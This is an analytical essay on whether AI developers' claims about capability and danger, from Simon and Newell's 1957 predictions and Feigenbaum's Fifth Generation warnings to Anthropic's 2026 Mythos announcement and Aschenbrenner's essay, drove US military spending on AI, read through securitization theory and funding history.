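# How AI developers' claims about their technology shape military demand and make AI a security issue

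## What securitization means and how a claim about AI could lead to military spending

The United States military has paid for artificial intelligence research since the 1950s. Most federal support for the field has come from the Defense Department, especially its research agency DARPA, founded as ARPA in 1958. Over the same decades, AI developers have told their military sponsors what the technology would soon do. A capability claim is a developer's public statement about what its systems can do or soon will do. It is also a risk warning when it stresses harm, such as misuse, loss of control or human extinction. Developers often add race framing, which presents AI as a contest that their own country must win against a named rival. In international relations theory, securitization is the process by which talk like this can turn an ordinary issue into a matter of survival.

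A 1983 book and a 2026 company announcement both linked AI to national security. The book, by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, described a Japanese government programme to build intelligent computers and urged the United States to start its own national plan at once. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), a magazine version of the book, raised the "dark thought" that AI might slip out of American hands, harming industry, living standards and "our national defense". *Fifth Generation (Book Review)* (Schlossstein, 1983) reported Feigenbaum and McCorduck's view that the defence implications alone were reason enough to take AI seriously. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it did not plan to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, because the model could find and exploit software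 flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) added that the company was discussing the model with US officials and that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were promoting a technology and Anthropic was warning about one, yet both ended by telling a government that it had a stake. Both also had commercial interests. Feigenbaum had cofounded two companies that marketed AI software, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books mentioned, and Anthropic sells access to its models. These interests do not make either of them wrong. Mythos Preview had found, among other things, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It is therefore unclear whether statements like these create military demand or only describe something the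 military would have wanted anyway. The 2026 announcement also raises the question of whether calling a technology dangerous makes it look like something a state must own.

### Securitization

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School set out securitization theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when people present it as one and others accept that claim, and that the size of the danger does not decide this by itself. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner called superintelligence a matter of national security, gives a hypothetical example. Country A builds a coal power plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten people a year in country B. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. If A fired a missile that killed five people,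 B might consider bombing the launch site, although the missile did less harm.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the theory's five parts before applying them to American documents. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, presents something as an existential threat. The referent object is whatever the actor says is under threat, which in the classic case is the state. The actor then calls for exceptional measures, meaning steps outside the ordinary rules of politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. An audience accepts or rejects the case, and until it accepts, the actor has only made a securitizing move. In 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project,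 the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. In the theory's terms, the recommendation was a securitizing move that Congress could accept or reject.

According to *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on how commercial AI becomes a strategic matter, audiences resist abstract stories of threat about technology they have used, because their own experience competes with the story. They resist little when they have no such experience. An officer who has struggled with a clumsy program knows what it cannot do, but nobody has used a system that does not exist yet. If this is right, claims about future AI should persuade officials more easily than claims about the AI they already use.

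In their theory of securitization, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde deliberately leave aside whether a threat is real; they "do not try to peek behind this". An issue can be both securitized and truly dangerous, so saying that someone has securitized AI does not mean that they fooled anybody. Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, objects that the theory cannot explain why actors securitize, beyond repeating the reasons they give. She proposes looking at who benefits. If the policy that follows matches the alarm, she infers that the speaker meant to protect the referent object. If it does not, the speaker may have been the one who benefited, for instance by keeping its funding, and she calls this "agent benefiting securitisation". Her main case is American talk of environmental security under the Clinton administrations, where she argues that action never matched the rhetoric.

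Floyd also changes the test for successful securitization. In her account, it has taken place when the relevant body changes its behaviour and cites the threat as justification, whether or not an audience has accepted the argument. This test is useful for studying military spending because setting a budget is a behaviour that leaves records.

Talk about security can also be about either threats or risks. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and riskification*, defines threats as direct causes of harm and risks as the conditions that make harm possible. Threat-based talk usually involves an enemy, and it justifies defence, secrecy and freedom from the usual constraints. Risk-based talk justifies precaution, safety margins and long-term management. Corry considers the politics of risk separate from securitization, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat it as a second form. They class as threat-based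 a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, and counted 696 references to China in it. They class President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as risk-based. It dealt with dangers in areas ranging from biotechnology to critical infrastructure, mostly in the language of regulation. They add that some of its demands, such as reports from the developers of large models, would be routine in aviation or pharmaceuticals. A warning about AI risk can therefore lead to regulation or testing instead of military spending.

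Securitization theory uses the term macrosecuritization when the thing under threat is humanity or the whole international order. One AI example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Buzan and Wæver (2009) observe in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* that states easily cast one another as threats, while appeals on behalf of the whole system struggle to find an audience. The political scientist Nathan Sears examined ten such appeals, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss, and concluded that they failed where the great powers put national security ahead of the shared danger, as *Against Aschenbrenner* recounts. Leading scientists asked for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, but Truman was "only half persuaded" and Stalin apparently never considered the idea, according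 to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a journal article on the history of the bomb. One text can appeal to both shared danger and national security. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 announcement of severe consequences for economies and public safety, and further down of the lead that America and its allies must keep. A defence ministry may well pay attention only to the part about the lead.

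### How defence money reaches AI

Congress appropriates money each year, and the Defense Department commits it to particular projects. The oldest route to AI is the research grant or contract, in which DARPA or one of the services' research offices pays a university or company laboratory to investigate something, with no promise that anyone will use the result. Under a prototype agreement, which Congress allows the department to make outside most of its ordinary purchasing rules, the department pays a company to build and test a working version. If the trial succeeds and the company won the work in a competition, the department can move to large-scale buying without holding another. Ordinary contracts then pay for finished goods and services. Many of these deals have a ceiling, the most the department may spend under them, and headlines usually report that figure. The department obligates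 money, or legally commits it, order by order and pays as the supplier delivers, so an agreement with a ceiling of $100 million could begin with an obligation of $1 million and never go much higher. To judge how far a claim about AI affected spending, researchers need to look at obligations and payments. The ceiling indicates what officials hoped for or wanted to announce.

### From claim to spending

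*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues that securitization theory explains well why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about how institutions then act on it. If developers' claims do drive spending, something like the following sequence has to happen.

1. A developer makes a claim, in public or directly to a sponsor.
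2. Officials come to believe it, or at least find it useful. What reaches them is often a retelling. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an article on Mythos Preview, has the company judging the model too dangerous for public release. Anthropic's own page was drier: it planned no general release and wanted better safeguards first.
3. The belief turns into a budget request, and Congress funds it.
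4. The department buys something, by grant, prototype agreement or contract.
5. The purchase works, or fails, or does something useful but much smaller than the claim.
6. Officials react. They expand the programme, cut it, or turn on the developer. Some past cuts went deep enough for the field to have a name for them, an AI winter.

The sequence can stop at any step, and officials can believe a claim without buying anything. In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, Davutoğlu argues that Washington now treats the most capable models as a strategic capability to be secured rather than left to the market, even where formal contracts remain limited. Her evidence includes export controls on advanced chips, federal agencies that seek early access to models, and security officials who consult AI executives. If she is right, a study that looked only at contracts would miss a good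 part of the effect.

If developers' claims drive military spending, we would expect developers to speak first and officials to adopt their wording and forecasts. We would also expect funding to arrive before anyone has demonstrated a working system, and disappointment to follow when the promised date passes.

The most obvious rival to the securitization explanation is that militaries want AI because it works, or soon will. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that American defence plans need deep changes because they took shape over decades when almost nobody foresaw broadly capable machines. Davutoğlu leans the same way when she writes that companies lose their neutrality because their capabilities become indispensable, whatever their mission statements promise. On this view, spending should follow demonstrations that outsiders can check, and stay flat in years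 when the promises grow and the systems do not improve. The first people to ask for more should be those who have tried the systems, such as officers, analysts and independent testers. When a developer announces a system that works and an army buys it, both explanations fit equally well. Evidence can distinguish them only where a developer claimed more than the system could do, or where a system improved and nobody advertised it.

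A foreign rival can also create demand with no help from developers. The government created DARPA itself, for example, in the near-panic that followed the Soviet Sputnik launches of 1957, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* records that Defense Secretary Neil McElroy did so over the military's opposition. If rivalry is the cause, spending on several technologies should jump together after an event abroad and fall as the rival weakens. Politicians and intelligence officials should also raise the alarm before any laboratory does. Here too the explanations are hard to separate, because officials may learn about the rival from developers. Japan had announced its computer programme in October 1981, well before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out, so American officials could have worried about it without them, and telling the explanations apart depends on whether they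 did.

Agencies must justify their budgets every year. An agency may already have a programme planned and use whatever claim will get it through Congress, in which case the developer's claim helps justify the spending more than it causes it. This is close to what Floyd means by agent-benefiting securitization. In such a case, the plan would predate the claim, requests would follow the budget calendar or a threat to the agency's own funds, and the justification would change while the programme stayed much the same. Agency officials would also speak before the developers, or would have invited them to speak.

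More than one of these can be true at once. It seems quite possible, for instance, that a foreign rival determines how much money is available and developers' claims determine who gets it. A single comparison of spending before and after a famous book or press release would not show this.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Historians can use archives and interviews to put events in order, which is most of what they need to establish who spoke first. They cannot know what would have happened in the 1980s without the book, and people who ran a programme tend to remember it as their own idea. A company's published texts show what it said and when, but not why it said it or whether anyone in government listened.

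Studies that code collections of documents, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did with 25 texts, can trace which institutions use which vocabulary but cannot establish that one institution persuaded another. Survey experiments come closer to showing cause and effect because researchers randomly assign people to read different wordings and then compare their answers. But the respondents seldom write defence budgets, and reading a paragraph on a screen only weakly resembles receiving years of briefings.

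Contract records are the best source for amounts and dates, though they omit classified work and have the problem with ceilings described earlier. They rarely show the real reasons for a contract. Enough time has passed since the early warnings about atomic and biological weapons to know how states responded, but there are few such cases, and software differs from both in ways that could matter. A dispute that can be followed almost day by day, such as the one in 2026 over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, gives the closest view of how officials react to a warning. But it is only one case, and officials' private reasons may not come out for years.

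## From promises to a foreign threat: AI researchers and defence money, 1957 to 1983

In November 1957, about six weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology gave a banquet talk in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan military and business operations. His co-author, Allen Newell, also worked for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the Air Force had set up after the Second World War. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that computers would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories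 in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about how such programs behave.

Simon reasoned that computers had so far handled only problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, such as production scheduling. Most executive decisions are vaguer. He and Newell worked with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help and sometimes fail, and their program, the Logic Theorist, had used them to prove theorems in formal logic. Simon concluded that machines "that think, that learn, and that create" already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) also quotes his warning that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". Besides the Logic Theorist, they included one that learned to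 tell the letter A from the letter O, one that played decent checkers, and one in Illinois that composed counterpoint.

Richard Bellman, a mathematician known for a method of planning sequences of decisions, objected in the same journal. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* opened with mock advice to would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. He called the claims magnificent but "not scientific writing", as Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of AI's booms and busts. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote him as also calling it irresponsible to say that machines think without explaining what the word means for a machine.

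In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) responded to charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They said they had used words like "think" in exactly the sense in which people use them about humans. They also argued that scientists who expected such machines within ten years had a duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders. In effect, they defended a capability claim as if it were a public warning. Bellman, their critic, turned out to be right about the dates, since the ten years ended in 1967 and a computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. By 1960, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, Simon had gone further and predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job that people did in organizations.

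### Who paid, and why

Garvey believes that the 1957 talk worked as a promise to the military, leading the new agency ARPA to follow AI closely and then to fund Simon, Newell and others at unprecedented levels for a decade. The order of events only weakly supports this. The Air Force had already covered almost the whole cost of the Logic Theorist through RAND, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing. The Air Force and the Navy's research office then funded most of the work at Carnegie until the early 1960s. ARPA did not open its Information Processing Techniques Office, which made AI research a large enterprise, until 1962.

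That office's first director, J.C.R. Licklider, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a defence contractor. He wanted commanders to be able to work with computers directly, and in 1964 he argued that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems. The talk may have made ARPA more receptive, but Licklider hardly needed persuading.

Licklider was an insider, which matters for securitization theory because the theory separates the speaker from the audience. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how he and a former MIT colleague developed the proposal for Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. He then apparently reviewed the proposal alone, sent it up for approval, and some years later returned to MIT to run the project. About a third of the project's annual budget of $2.3 million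 went to AI, with few specific objectives. Researchers had to persuade someone from their own circle who mostly agreed with them already, rather than a sceptical military.

IBM heard the same promises but reacted differently. Its researchers had helped to launch the field, and one of them co-wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop from which AI took its name. Yet around 1960 an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for AI. IBM had to sell products, while ARPA could afford long-term bets. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, but the column in Communications of the ACM, written by a historian, describes the sums as small beside military projects such as the SAGE air defence network. It calls the field's founders "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions.

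### Why the money tightened in the 1970s

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked in the field at the time, blamed the funding cuts on researchers' promises. Researchers, he recalled, fell into "a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first proposals promised ARPA far too much, and they delivered much less. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more. Eventually, in his account, officials who felt duped decided to teach some of the researchers a lesson and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. This is plausible, because a sponsor naturally compares each proposal with the one before it, and a more honest proposal makes the work look as if it has gone backwards. But this is one man's recollection, which a historian published about twenty years later, and several other changes were affecting defence research at the time.

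In the defence appropriation act for 1970, Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct and apparent military use. Senator Mike Mansfield, after whom the provision became known as the Mansfield Amendment, thought Vietnam showed that the Defense Department was out of control, and he wanted civilian agencies to fund basic science. The amendment had little to do with AI. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department kept its new rules. In 1972 ARPA became DARPA, with the added letter standing for "Defense". The agency's total budget, across all fields, shrank steadily in real terms between 1970 and 1976. AI researchers would have faced tighter funding even if they had made no predictions about their technology.

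The amendment also encouraged the sort of claims Moravec complained about. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office in those years, recalled that the office wrote its submissions to Congress on AI to stress the possible impact rather than the theory. The agency was now making promises too, because it had a budget to defend.

Some of the disappointment had nothing to do with Vietnam. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee set up by the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation, published a damning report on machine translation, which the military had funded generously. American funding for the work then largely stopped. This happened three years before the Mansfield Amendment, so it is a fairly clear case of sponsors checking a claim and withdrawing when it failed.

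The Lighthill report of 1973 is weaker evidence, although histories often give it a large role. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no background in AI, to survey the field. His report was scathing, especially about robotics. According to the Communications of the ACM column, the council commissioned him to justify withdrawing money from a controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. If so, the report mainly supported a decision that officials already wanted to make. The report did reach the United States, where the Pentagon convened its own panel, which raised some of the same questions. The National Research Council credits the two reviews with moving DARPA money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular.

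George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, asked the same six questions of every proposal, including what would count as success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. A group of AI researchers told him, as he remembered it, that his job was to give money to good people and ask no questions. He replied with an obscenity, and later said that they wanted "a cashier's booth" in the Pentagon. In the early 1970s, about 60 per cent of the computing office's money had gone to basic research and 40 per cent to applied work. Heilmeier roughly reversed the proportions and held the total flat.

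Other computing research did well under Heilmeier and the same rules. Robert Kahn, who was then building the links between computer networks that became the internet, had no difficulty justifying his projects to Heilmeier, because they worked and the armed forces were using them. The two had also been graduate students together at Princeton, which may also have helped. This comparison is better evidence that AI suffered for its record than Moravec's memory is. The Vietnam War led DARPA to demand results from everyone, and AI researchers found that demand so hard to meet because they had overpromised.

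DARPA's speech programme does not fit Moravec's account as well, because the sponsor was overambitious and the researchers urged caution. In 1971 Roberts wanted a machine that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone, and he went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. His own advisers, including Newell and Licklider, told him to aim for 1,000 words, on a restricted subject, from a few speakers in a quiet room. DARPA spent $3 million a year for five years, and one resulting system, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, came close to the reduced goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had agreed in advance how to test the systems. Some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and the agency dropped the planned second phase. Commercial dictation software later grew out of this work.

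It is also unclear how deep the cuts went. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", although the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results. The field as a whole kept growing. According to the Communications of the ACM column, the main professional group for AI had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by the middle of 1978, during what popular histories call the first AI winter. The column places the real AI winter in the late 1980s. Moravec may well be right about some contracts at a few famous laboratories, whose people went on to write the memoirs.

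### What Japan proposed in 1981

Japan began planning its own programme while DARPA was tightening its rules. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which had guided much of the country's post-war growth, wanted to know what computers Japan would need in the 1990s. In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, started a two-year study. *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (JIPDEC, 1981) set out the result. Tokyo hosted an international conference on the plan from 19 to 22 October 1981 (JIPDEC, 1982). The four earlier generations of computers had run on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then very densely packed chips. The "fifth generation" would differ from them in what it could do.

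JIPDEC's planners wanted computers that ordinary people could talk to in everyday language. The machines would understand speech and pictures, draw on stored knowledge, learn and make inferences, and write programs from a plain description of what the user needed. Their reasons were mostly domestic, and they did not list defence among the machines' roles. They hoped to raise productivity in farming, fishing, distribution and public services, save energy, and cope with the costs of an ageing population. They also wanted to meet foreign competition and contribute to international cooperation.

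*Aim of the Project*, a later summary by the project, describes a combination of logic programming and parallel hardware. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, for instance that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Clara's father, and that the mother of a parent is a grandmother. When asked who Clara's grandmother is, the computer looks for a proof and finds Anna. Many steps in a long proof do not depend on one another, so different processors can work on them at the same time. The planners hoped that machines with many processors would make such reasoning fast. An ordinary workstation of the time managed about 100,000 logical inferences a second, and they were aiming for between 100 million and a billion. The ten-year plan set aside three years for basic research, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype.

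Garvey puts the funding at $500 million. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives ¥54.15 billion and a staff of about 100 young engineers. That sum is about $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar. At the rate of about 250 yen when the project began in 1982, it is roughly $217 million, spread over a decade. IBM spent several times that amount on research in 1982 alone.

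By 1992 the project had produced a parallel logic language called KL1, several models of parallel machine to run it, and trial applications, including one in legal reasoning. *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, the project's own assessment, claimed that it had established the basic technology for large-scale parallel knowledge processing, and that nobody could have done so by extending conventional computers. An outside review, *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), began by describing Bibel's dealings with the project's researchers so that readers could allow for them. It praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and the gains in speed from parallelism. But the machines fell far short of the conversational computer of the 1981 plan. They also had no market, because general-purpose workstations had become so fast and cheap that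 few customers had a reason to buy special hardware for logic.

Failing in the market was not quite a failure by the project's own standards, because its end product was always meant to be a prototype. Garvey calls it the first of Japan's post-war national computing projects to concentrate on basic research, with no plans for commercial products, let alone for dominating the world economy. Japan had grown rich partly by improving on foreign inventions, which foreigners complained about, and the project was partly meant to show that the country could do original science. JIPDEC's planners wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more developed nations, and should set its own goals and meet its duty as an economic power by investing in a leading field. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, likewise describes a policy of becoming a technologically advanced nation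 while making an international contribution.

But the planners also expected the project to help Japan's computer industry and to give the country "bargaining power". Their committees included people from Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and Nippon Electric.

### How the project became a threat

Edward Feigenbaum knew the Japanese plans better than almost any other American. He had been Simon's student and had given up the search for general intelligence in favour of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. He began his first, DENDRAL, in 1965 with a geneticist and a philosopher. It worked out the structure of organic molecules from chemical measurements and came to rival expert chemists on some classes of compound. The Japanese planners drew loosely on the expert systems approach and consulted him. In an invited keynote at the Tokyo conference, he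 praised the project and called for more international collaboration. According to Garvey, as soon as he was home he began travelling to computer science departments around the United States, at his own expense, to warn them about the project.

His 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck developed the warning into an argument, starting from the claim that computers are creating a new wealth of nations in which information and knowledge matter more than land or raw materials. This was not an alarmist reading of Japanese thinking, since the JIPDEC planners had themselves proposed to cultivate information as a resource comparable to food and energy.

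Feigenbaum and McCorduck then argued that Japan, having few natural resources, had no choice but to dominate the existing computer industry and build a knowledge industry on top of it. JIPDEC's planners had also reasoned from scarcity, noting that Japan could not feed itself and had the lowest energy self-sufficiency of any developed country. But they concluded that it should invest in its educated workforce and in knowledge-intensive industries, a goal many countries could pursue at once without any of them dominating.

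From these two premises the authors inferred that the Fifth Generation project was Japan's attempt to become the world's leading industrial power. The inference also assumes that the prototype would work, that Japanese companies would turn it into products people wanted, and that American companies would make no progress in the meantime. The authors warned that without a response the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

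Feigenbaum and McCorduck then extended the argument from industry to the military, calling for a large American project of the same kind and describing it as "essential to the national defense". Nothing in the four social roles that JIPDEC set out for the machines suggested a Japanese military threat, and Japan was an American ally. The defence argument had to rest on the worry that American forces might one day depend on computers that only Japan could make. That worry was reasonable, but it concerned chips and factories much more than machines that reason.

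Garvey argues that AI researchers had used up their credibility with ARPA by the late 1970s, and that Feigenbaum needed a way to raise money other than making promises. He connected AI to Japan because the country's growing economic power already frightened the people who controlled budgets. "A threat is just as good as a promise", Garvey writes, because both are statements about the future that commit the speaker to a course of action.

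This last point is not quite right, and the mistake matters. Feigenbaum was not threatening anyone. He was warning Americans about what somebody else might do, and a warning of that kind commits the speaker to very little. Simon and Newell had staked their own reputations on the year 1967. If Japan's computer never arrived, the failure would be Japan's. Race framing also supplies evidence that a bare promise lacks, since a foreign government seemed ready to spend half a billion dollars on the idea. An official who doubted Feigenbaum might still trust the judgement of the ministry behind the Japanese economic miracle. (Feigenbaum's own expert systems had helped to inspire that ministry's plan, so the official would partly have been hearing Feigenbaum's opinion twice.)

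The weaker part of the thesis is its claim that promises had stopped working. Kahn took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow, and by 1982 the budget had risen from its low point to $82 million. The recovery therefore began about two years before the Tokyo conference, when no one in Washington had heard of a fifth generation. According to Roland and Shiman, many people in the field believed by then that AI was ready to leave the laboratory. The $82 million also covered networks and chips, so it does not show how far confidence in AI had recovered.

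### Weizenbaum's answer, and a defence of Feigenbaum

The reviewer who mentioned Feigenbaum's companies was Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA. In his October 1983 review of the book, he accepted that the Japanese were making a very ambitious claim, but pointed out that Simon and Newell had made almost the same one in 1958. If one believed the leaders of American AI, he wrote, what Japan hoped to build had been "already close to being realized" a quarter of a century earlier. The Japanese threat was only as serious as the prospect of building thinking machines, and Simon, who had taught Feigenbaum, had been wrong about that prospect.

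Believers replied that the early predictions had failed because computers were too weak, and that chips were improving fast. The available figures give this argument little support. Roland and Shiman report an estimate that the brain performs about 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations a second, compared with about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> for computers at the end of the 1970s. Estimates of this kind vary enormously. Taken at face value, this one implies a fifty-billion-fold gap, which would take about seventy years to close if computers doubled in speed every two years, far longer than the ten-year Japanese effort.

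Weizenbaum's objection does not answer all of Feigenbaum's case. Japan could hurt American industry without building a thinking machine. It had already overtaken American companies in cars and consumer electronics and was moving into chip manufacture and memory. Roland and Shiman write that this expansion was "already causing alarm in military circles" when the Tokyo plan appeared. An ambitious ten-year programme could also train engineers and improve components even if it failed at its stated goal. The CIA's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo from late January of the year the book came out, listed the Fifth Generation among three Japanese national projects, under the heading of Japan's wish to lead in supercomputers. Feigenbaum had been lecturing for more than a year by then, so the memo does not prove that officials became worried without his help, but it does show that the concern reached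 well beyond his readers.

The best defence of Feigenbaum is JIPDEC's own report, which said that Japan was taking a leading role in computer technology worldwide, that information was a resource like food and energy, and that the project would give the country bargaining power. An American who read this in 1981, when Detroit's carmakers were in trouble, could easily see a challenge. Feigenbaum was also right that expert systems had commercial uses. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called them the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research, but said they had serious weaknesses. He greatly overestimated the Japanese project, but so did many well-informed people in 1982, including some who had no AI companies to promote. His change of tone between Tokyo and the American lecture circuit is harder to excuse.

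### Which responses came before the book

Garvey writes that two American counter-programmes followed the book "within months" and that similar programmes in Europe came after them. The American programmes were DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research company jointly owned by thirteen American firms. Britain had the Alvey Programme, and the European Community had ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology.

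| Response | Who paid | Planned size | First steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | Member companies | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Executives met in February 1982; incorporated in August 1982 |
| Alvey | British government and industry | About £350 million, or $500 million, over five years | Officials went to Tokyo in October 1981; committee reported in 1982; government approved it in April 1983 |
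| ESPRIT | European Community and industry | About $1.5 billion over five years | Pilot phase agreed in December 1982; full programme adopted in February 1984 |

MCC already existed when the book appeared. William Norris, head of the computer maker Control Data, had called the first meeting, and the founding companies were worried about Japanese competition in chips and computers generally. The substance of the Alvey plan was also ready before the book came out. British officials had gone to the Tokyo conference, where they could hear the Japanese present their plans and Feigenbaum praise them. The Europeans had agreed on a pilot phase of ESPRIT in 1982, before DARPA announced its programme, although Garvey suggests that DARPA's large budget inspired ESPRIT.

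So the book cannot have caused any of the three programmes, although Feigenbaum's lectures, which began in late 1981, might have reached some of the people involved in them. The lectures were mainly for university departments, while the founders of MCC were company executives with Japanese competitors. The more likely common cause is the Tokyo announcement, which came on top of a decade of Japanese success in other industries. Garvey is right that a foreign threat made money easier to get, but for these three programmes that effect did not depend on Feigenbaum's description of the threat.

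It also did not lead mainly to military spending. Private companies initially funded MCC, although they chose a retired admiral, Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, to run it. Civilian departments led Alvey, with the Ministry of Defence as a junior sponsor. ESPRIT was a civilian programme in which participating firms matched the Community's funding. Governments mostly treated the Fifth Generation as a problem for industrial policy, and each assigned it to whichever institution normally funded computing research. In the United States that institution was DARPA, which announced its Strategic Computing programme later in 1983. The book came out early enough to have influenced that programme, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

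## What AI companies say now about military power, rivals and danger

Feigenbaum and McCorduck built their 1983 case around a rival country, but the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 named no country. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of academics. The statement described a danger to all of humanity and called for making it "a global priority", but did not say what any government should do. It made no explicit claim about AI's capabilities, although a technology that could end humanity would have to be extremely powerful. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a Senate committee that an agency should license the most powerful models. At that point the companies' leaders were presenting AI to the state mainly as a hazard to regulate.

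### Superintelligence as a weapon

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024) raised the issue of rivals again in *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI could match human AI researchers by about 2027, and that these automated researchers would then quickly build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted the essay to wake up the American elite, much as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had done about the Soviet Union in 1946.

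Aschenbrenner's military argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts from the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He then supposes that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. If so, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as great an advantage as the coalition had, and might let whoever held it find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

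The argument is weakest where it moves from research to weapons. The coalition's soldiers already had better tanks and had trained with them, whereas a country with a lead in superintelligence would still have to build whatever its automated scientists designed. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would run the factories and build more of them, and that superhuman hacking might cripple an opponent before the factories had finished. His military claim therefore depends on further forecasts about robots or hacking, which could prove wrong even if his forecast about AI models is right.

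The rival in his essay is China, which he thought could catch up by building power stations faster than America and stealing the algorithms. He expected Beijing to make an all-out attempt once its leadership "wakes up", and thought the United States should plan on that assumption. Feigenbaum, by contrast, could point to a programme that Japan had already published.

Aschenbrenner also gave an influential safety reason for winning. He thought that building superintelligence would be dangerous and might require a halt of, say, six months at a critical moment. A country could pause that long if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. He called a treaty on safety "fanciful", since either side would gain too much by breaking it. On this reasoning, the more dangerous AI is, the more important it becomes to be far ahead. He therefore wanted the state to lock down the laboratories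 against spies and treat superintelligence as the country's "most important national defense project", as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

Altman made a milder version of the case in The Washington Post the next month, claiming much less about weapons than Aschenbrenner had. He said the only choice was between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits, and authoritarian AI, which governments such as Russia's and China's would use to cement their power. He asked for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on exports, and new international bodies to set norms. He described a threat to a political system, whereas the warning in May 2023 had been about a threat to the human species.

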